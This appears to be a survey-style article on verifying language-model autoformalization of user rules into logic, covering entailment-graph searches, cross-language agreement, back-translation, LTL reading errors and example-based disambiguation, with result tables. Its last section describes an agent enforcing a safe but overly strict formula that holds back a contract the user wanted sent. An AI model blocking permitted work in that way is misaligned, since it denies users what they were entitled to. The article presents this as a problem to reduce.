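The downward search looks for the weakest sufficient formulas, and the upward search looks for the strongest necessary ones. Each arrow requires only one question. Suppose the search has already established that u is sufficient and is now testing a weaker formula v. Every case that v allows is either one that u allows or one of the added cases, v ∧ ¬u. So v is sufficient exactly when all the added cases satisfy the user's sentence.

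The paper's main example is the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A model might translate it in four ways.

| Candidate | What every payment request needs |
|---|---|
| Certificate and token | Certificates from both the client and the service, and a signed token that authorises payments |
| Certificate and address | Certificates from both sides, and an approved network address |
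| Certificate | Certificates from both sides |
| Any credential | A valid key, token or certificate |

Each of the two-part formulas implies "certificate", which implies "any credential". Neither two-part formula implies the other.

Now suppose regulations require the service to have two independent layers of authentication. The downward search starts at the two-part formulas, both of which provide two layers. Moving from "certificate and token" to "certificate" would add services with only one layer, so the model answers no. It answers no for "certificate and address" for the same reason, and the search keeps both formulas.

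The upward search starts at "any credential", which the rule guarantees. According to the paper, the model also labels certificates as guaranteed by the rule, but not tokens or approved addresses in particular. The search therefore stops at "certificate".

The two answers differ on services that use certificates but satisfy neither two-part formula. The question for the user is whether the second layer must be a token or an approved address, or whether some other layer would do. The answers also differ on a service where some requests carry a token and others come from an approved address, so the user may need to say whether the second layer can vary between requests.

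The model's "yes" about certificates is debatable, because a token and an approved address would also make two layers. If that answer is wrong, customers who rely on certificates have a protection in mind that the rule does not guarantee.

The same graph works in other settings because only the model's answers change. The last row below uses a fifth candidate, which requires credentials only on requests that arrive.

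| Setting | Weakest sufficient formula | Strongest necessary formula | What to ask the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments on an open network, under a standard that requires payment-specific authorisation | Certificate and token | Certificate and token | Nothing |
| Two independent layers required | Certificate and token, or certificate and address | Certificate | Would another second layer do? |
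| Trusted internal network | Any credential | A credential on each request that arrives | Must the service enforce the rule before it has any traffic? |

The last question matters because the weaker formula can also be satisfied vacuously. For example, a new service that nobody has connected to the network has received no request without a credential, so it satisfies the formula even if it enforces nothing.

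### Results and the assumption behind them

Acar and Goldweber tested the method on 64 rules for configuring Amazon's cloud services. For 44 rules, all the candidate formulas were equivalent. An expert judged the choices for the other 20 after deploying configurations that met or broke each rule.

| How the method chose a formula | Matched the expert's reading | Too strict | Unsafe | Chose nothing |
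|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest group of equivalent formulas (majority vote) | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Language model picked the most consistent formula | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Language model judged each formula separately | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Entailment Graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Majority vote was unsafe in 25% of these cases and the Entailment Graph in none. Judging each formula separately did badly even though it used the same model, which suggests that the smaller questions about differences between formulas are easier to answer. In three cases, the separate judgements contradicted each other because the model approved a weak formula and rejected a stronger one that implied it.

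One rule requires logging for every method in a "stage", which is a deployed version of a web interface. Four of the ten formulas, the largest group, required logging only if the stage had any methods, so they accepted a stage with no methods. The expert counted such a stage as a violation. The Entailment Graph selected a formula that also required at least one method. The two formulas differed only on stages without methods, so comparing them isolated the case in dispute.

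Twenty cases is a small sample, since a method that makes an unsafe choice 5% of the time would make none in 20 independent cases about 36% of the time. A larger test added two altered versions of each rule and produced 152 statements with competing formulas. A language model flagged 13 of the Entailment Graph's choices as suspicious, and the researchers inspected these by hand. They confirmed that three were unsafe choices caused by the model's wrong answers. In the other ten cases, none of the candidates was sufficient, but the program returned one anyway because it did not check the formulas where the search started.

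If those ten cases count as failures to find an answer, three unsafe choices remain. The paper concludes that the method was safe in "at least" 149 of the 152 cases, but 149 is the maximum, because nobody inspected the choices that the language model did not flag.

Two of the three confirmed errors concerned an encryption setting that must be "ENABLED". The chosen formula also accepted "enabled" in lower case, which does not turn encryption on. In the third, a rule about code ended with "(Node.js and Python only)". The model read this as applying the rule only to those two languages, so the formula accepted code in other languages, which the service cannot run.

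The proof that the method is safe assumes the model never answers "yes" when the correct answer is "no". A wrong "no" only stops the search early and leaves a stricter formula than necessary. To test this assumption, the researchers substituted the expert's formula for the English sentence and had a solver check the model's 30 "yes" answers in the 20 cases. The solver confirmed 22, refuted one and could not decide seven. The model also gave the same answer all five times for about 86% of the questions, but a model can repeat a misreading. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the candidates, answered the questions and flagged the suspicious choices, so one misreading could affect all three stages.

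### Translating the sentence into two formal languages

Majority vote fails when a model makes the same mistake repeatedly. In the task about the last drop in a list, Qwen3.6-Flash wrote 30 formulas. Eight of them wrongly accepted −1 for every list and only five were correct, so the wrong formula would win a vote.

Dai and colleagues try to make such repetition less likely by having the model translate the sentence into two small formal languages. A program creates both languages by splitting the model's first ten formulas in different ways. For the rule "if the agent sends the contract, the client has approved it," one language might have a single building block for "if the agent sends the contract, then …", while the other might have separate blocks for "if … then …" and "the agent sends the contract". Both languages can express the rule, but the model has to construct it differently in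 each. The method accepts a formula only if a solver proves that a translation in one language is equivalent to a translation in the other.

The table compares this method with majority vote on two sets of programming tasks, averaged over three model settings. A specification counts as correct if it accepts every tested correct output and rejects every tested faulty program.

| Measure | HumanEval+, vote | HumanEval+, two languages | LiveCodeBench, vote | LiveCodeBench, two languages |
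|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an accepted specification | 73.3% | 29.8% | 48.8% | 8.8% |
| Accepted specifications that were correct, averaged by task | 33.1% | 50.8% | 20.2% | 46.6% |

The two-language method is more reliable when it accepts a specification, but it leaves most tasks without one. The tasks it covers may also be easier, which would explain part of its advantage. Even after the solver had proved that two translations agreed, only about half of the accepted specifications passed the correctness tests, although solver timeouts caused some of the failures.

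Agreement does not rule out a mistake that both translations share, such as taking "the client" to mean anyone at the client's firm. The same problem arises when one model translates both a plan and a rule. The translations can also agree when both lack a condition that the user left out and the model failed to infer.

The translations in the two languages also come from the same first formulas, so they can inherit the same errors. On HumanEval+, two wrong translations were equivalent 25.2% of the time within one language and 21.9% of the time across the two languages. On LiveCodeBench, the rate was 10.1% within one language and 5.7% across the two. Wrong acceptances made up 38.9% of the method's 216 failures, and in most of these acceptances none of the first formulas was correct.

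Disagreement can still be useful. One task asks whether a word or any of its rotations appears inside another word, but does not say what should happen when the second word is empty. Eight of the ten translations in one language required "false" for an empty word, while all ten in the other required "true". Each set looked convincing alone, and only comparing them showed that the user had a decision to make.

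### Translating the formula back into English

Another check is to turn the formula back into English and compare it with the original sentence. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026) do this in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* with Monty, a tool that translates statements about what Java code should do.

Monty generates five candidate formulas and has a language model describe each in English. The model then checks whether every clause in the user's sentence has a counterpart in the description, and vice versa, which can reveal both missing and added conditions. Monty discards low-scoring formulas and keeps the best one that the code satisfies and the best one that the code violates, since the user's statement may be true or false of the code. If it finds one of each, it looks for a concrete case that distinguishes them and asks the user about it.

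For example, one sentence is about inserting an item at a "valid" position in a list. A formula that covered every position except the end of the list scored too low, because its English description revealed the missing case. Another formula failed when the inserted item was empty, but its description was too general to show the fault and matched the original sentence perfectly, so Monty had to use the empty item as its test case.

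Monty improves reliability partly by withholding doubtful answers. On 416 statements, Qwen2.5-Coder's first formula was correct 75.0% of the time. Monty's answers were correct 91.6% of the time, but that figure falls to 75.7% if unanswered tasks count as failures. Newer models had less room to improve. On a subset of 96 statements, Claude Opus 4.8's first formula was correct 90.6% of the time, and Monty raised the share of correct answers to 92.6%.

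The method did worse on 66 statements that the researchers had deliberately made wrong or misleading. With Qwen2.5-Coder, the share of correct formulas fell from 16.7% for first attempts to 7.6% with Monty. Liu and colleagues suggest that models tend to write statements that look valid even when the user's statement isn't. An agent might similarly replace a user's unusual rule, such as waiting a full day after approval before sending a contract, with a more familiar one.

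The question to the user had little effect on the main results. It came up in only nine of the 416 tasks for each of the two models, and a program that had the correct formula answered in the user's place.

### Showing the user a formula or an example

A user who understands LTL could check the formula by reading it, but even trained readers make mistakes. Greenman and colleagues began the research behind *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them attended a talk in which a roboticist explained LTL incorrectly and nobody in the audience noticed. They then tested students on a logic course and researchers who had used LTL.

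| Task | Students, 2021 | Researchers, 2021 | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% wrong | 28% wrong | 47% wrong |
| Judge whether a trace satisfies a formula | 12% showed a misconception | 3% | 14% |

The last row counts only answers that revealed an identifiable misconception, so the full error rates may be higher. All three groups made more errors when writing formulas than when explaining them in English.

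When people wrote formulas, the operator they most often left out was "always". Without it, a rule such as a → F s applies only at the first step. If the client approves the contract at the second step, the formula does not require the agent to send it. Some readers thought that "red until green" required the red light to go off when the green one came on, although LTL allows both to be on.

These mistakes matter when a user approves an agent's formula. A user who confuses "until" with "weak until" might approve ¬s U a for the contract rule, which makes the client's approval compulsory. An easier check is to ask the user, "If the client refuses and the agent sends nothing, is that acceptable?" The user can answer without knowing any logic, and the answer shows which of the two formulas they meant.

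In *Automating Requirements Formalization*, Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) use such examples to choose among many candidate formulas. Their system, ARTEMIS, first has a language model rewrite the requirement in restricted English, where every phrase has a fixed logical meaning. For an aircraft warning, "upon limit" applies the first time a sensor exceeds its limit, while "whenever limit" applies every time. ARTEMIS then splits the requirement into parts, asks the user to confirm the split, and shows short traces for each part, asking the user to accept or reject each trace.

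ARTEMIS chooses traces that about half the remaining candidates allow, so each answer eliminates about half of the candidates. The four readings of the contract rule below illustrate this.

| Reading | Client approves, agent corrects the address and sends, client approves again | Client refuses, agent sends nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Precedence, ¬s W a | allows | allows |
| Ordinary until, ¬s U a | allows | forbids |
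| Succession | forbids | allows |
| Chain precedence | forbids | allows |

If the user accepts the first trace, only precedence and ordinary until remain, and the user's answer on the second trace decides between them. If the user rejects it, a different second trace can separate succession from chain precedence. Two answers are therefore enough for four candidates, and four can be enough for 16, whereas comparing 16 candidates in pairs could take up to 15 answers.

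Mendoza and colleagues report 1.57 times the translation accuracy of earlier methods. For requirements with more than ten candidates, ARTEMIS reduced the effort of checking them by a factor of 2.52 on average. Rapid elimination is risky, however, because if the user misjudges one trace, the correct formula is eliminated and later questions compare only wrong ones. The user also can't recover the intended meaning by judging examples if no candidate expresses it.

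Some questions may concern details the user doesn't care about. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, distinguish between details that a speaker expects the listener to infer and details for which any choice is acceptable. A formal language may force the translator to specify both. A user who asks for approval before sending may care who approves but not whether approval comes by email or telephone. If the formula specifies email, the agent has added a restriction the user didn't intend.

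Commercial tools have begun to present such questions to users without showing the logic. The *Requirements analysis* feature of Kiro, a programming tool, translates software requirements into formal logic and presents each ambiguity or contradiction as a choice between two options. The user can also let a language model choose, which saves time but means that a model again decides what the user meant.

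### When a safe formula blocks what the user wanted

A formula can be safe to enforce but useless. For example, a rule that forbids every action is sufficient for any constraint, because it allows nothing the user forbade. In the 152-statement test, the formula that joined all the candidates with "and" passed the paper's automatic safety check every time, because the check penalised only formulas that were too weak.

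Less extreme formulas can also defeat the user's goal. An agent that enforces "approval in writing" will hold back a contract that the client approved by phone, even if the offer expires in an hour.

Using both searches can reduce this problem. Acar and Goldweber prove that, if one formula really is sufficient and the other necessary, every case satisfies the sufficient formula, violates the necessary one, or satisfies the necessary formula but not the sufficient one. In the contract example, the agent could respond differently to each of these three groups.

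| What has happened | Group | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| The client has approved in writing | Satisfies the sufficient formula | Send the contract |
| Nobody at the client's firm has approved | Violates the necessary formula if the agent sends | Hold the contract |
| The client has approved by telephone | In the gap | Ask the user |

The agent then asks only when the readings call for different actions, as Li, Lin and colleagues recommend for preferences the user left open.
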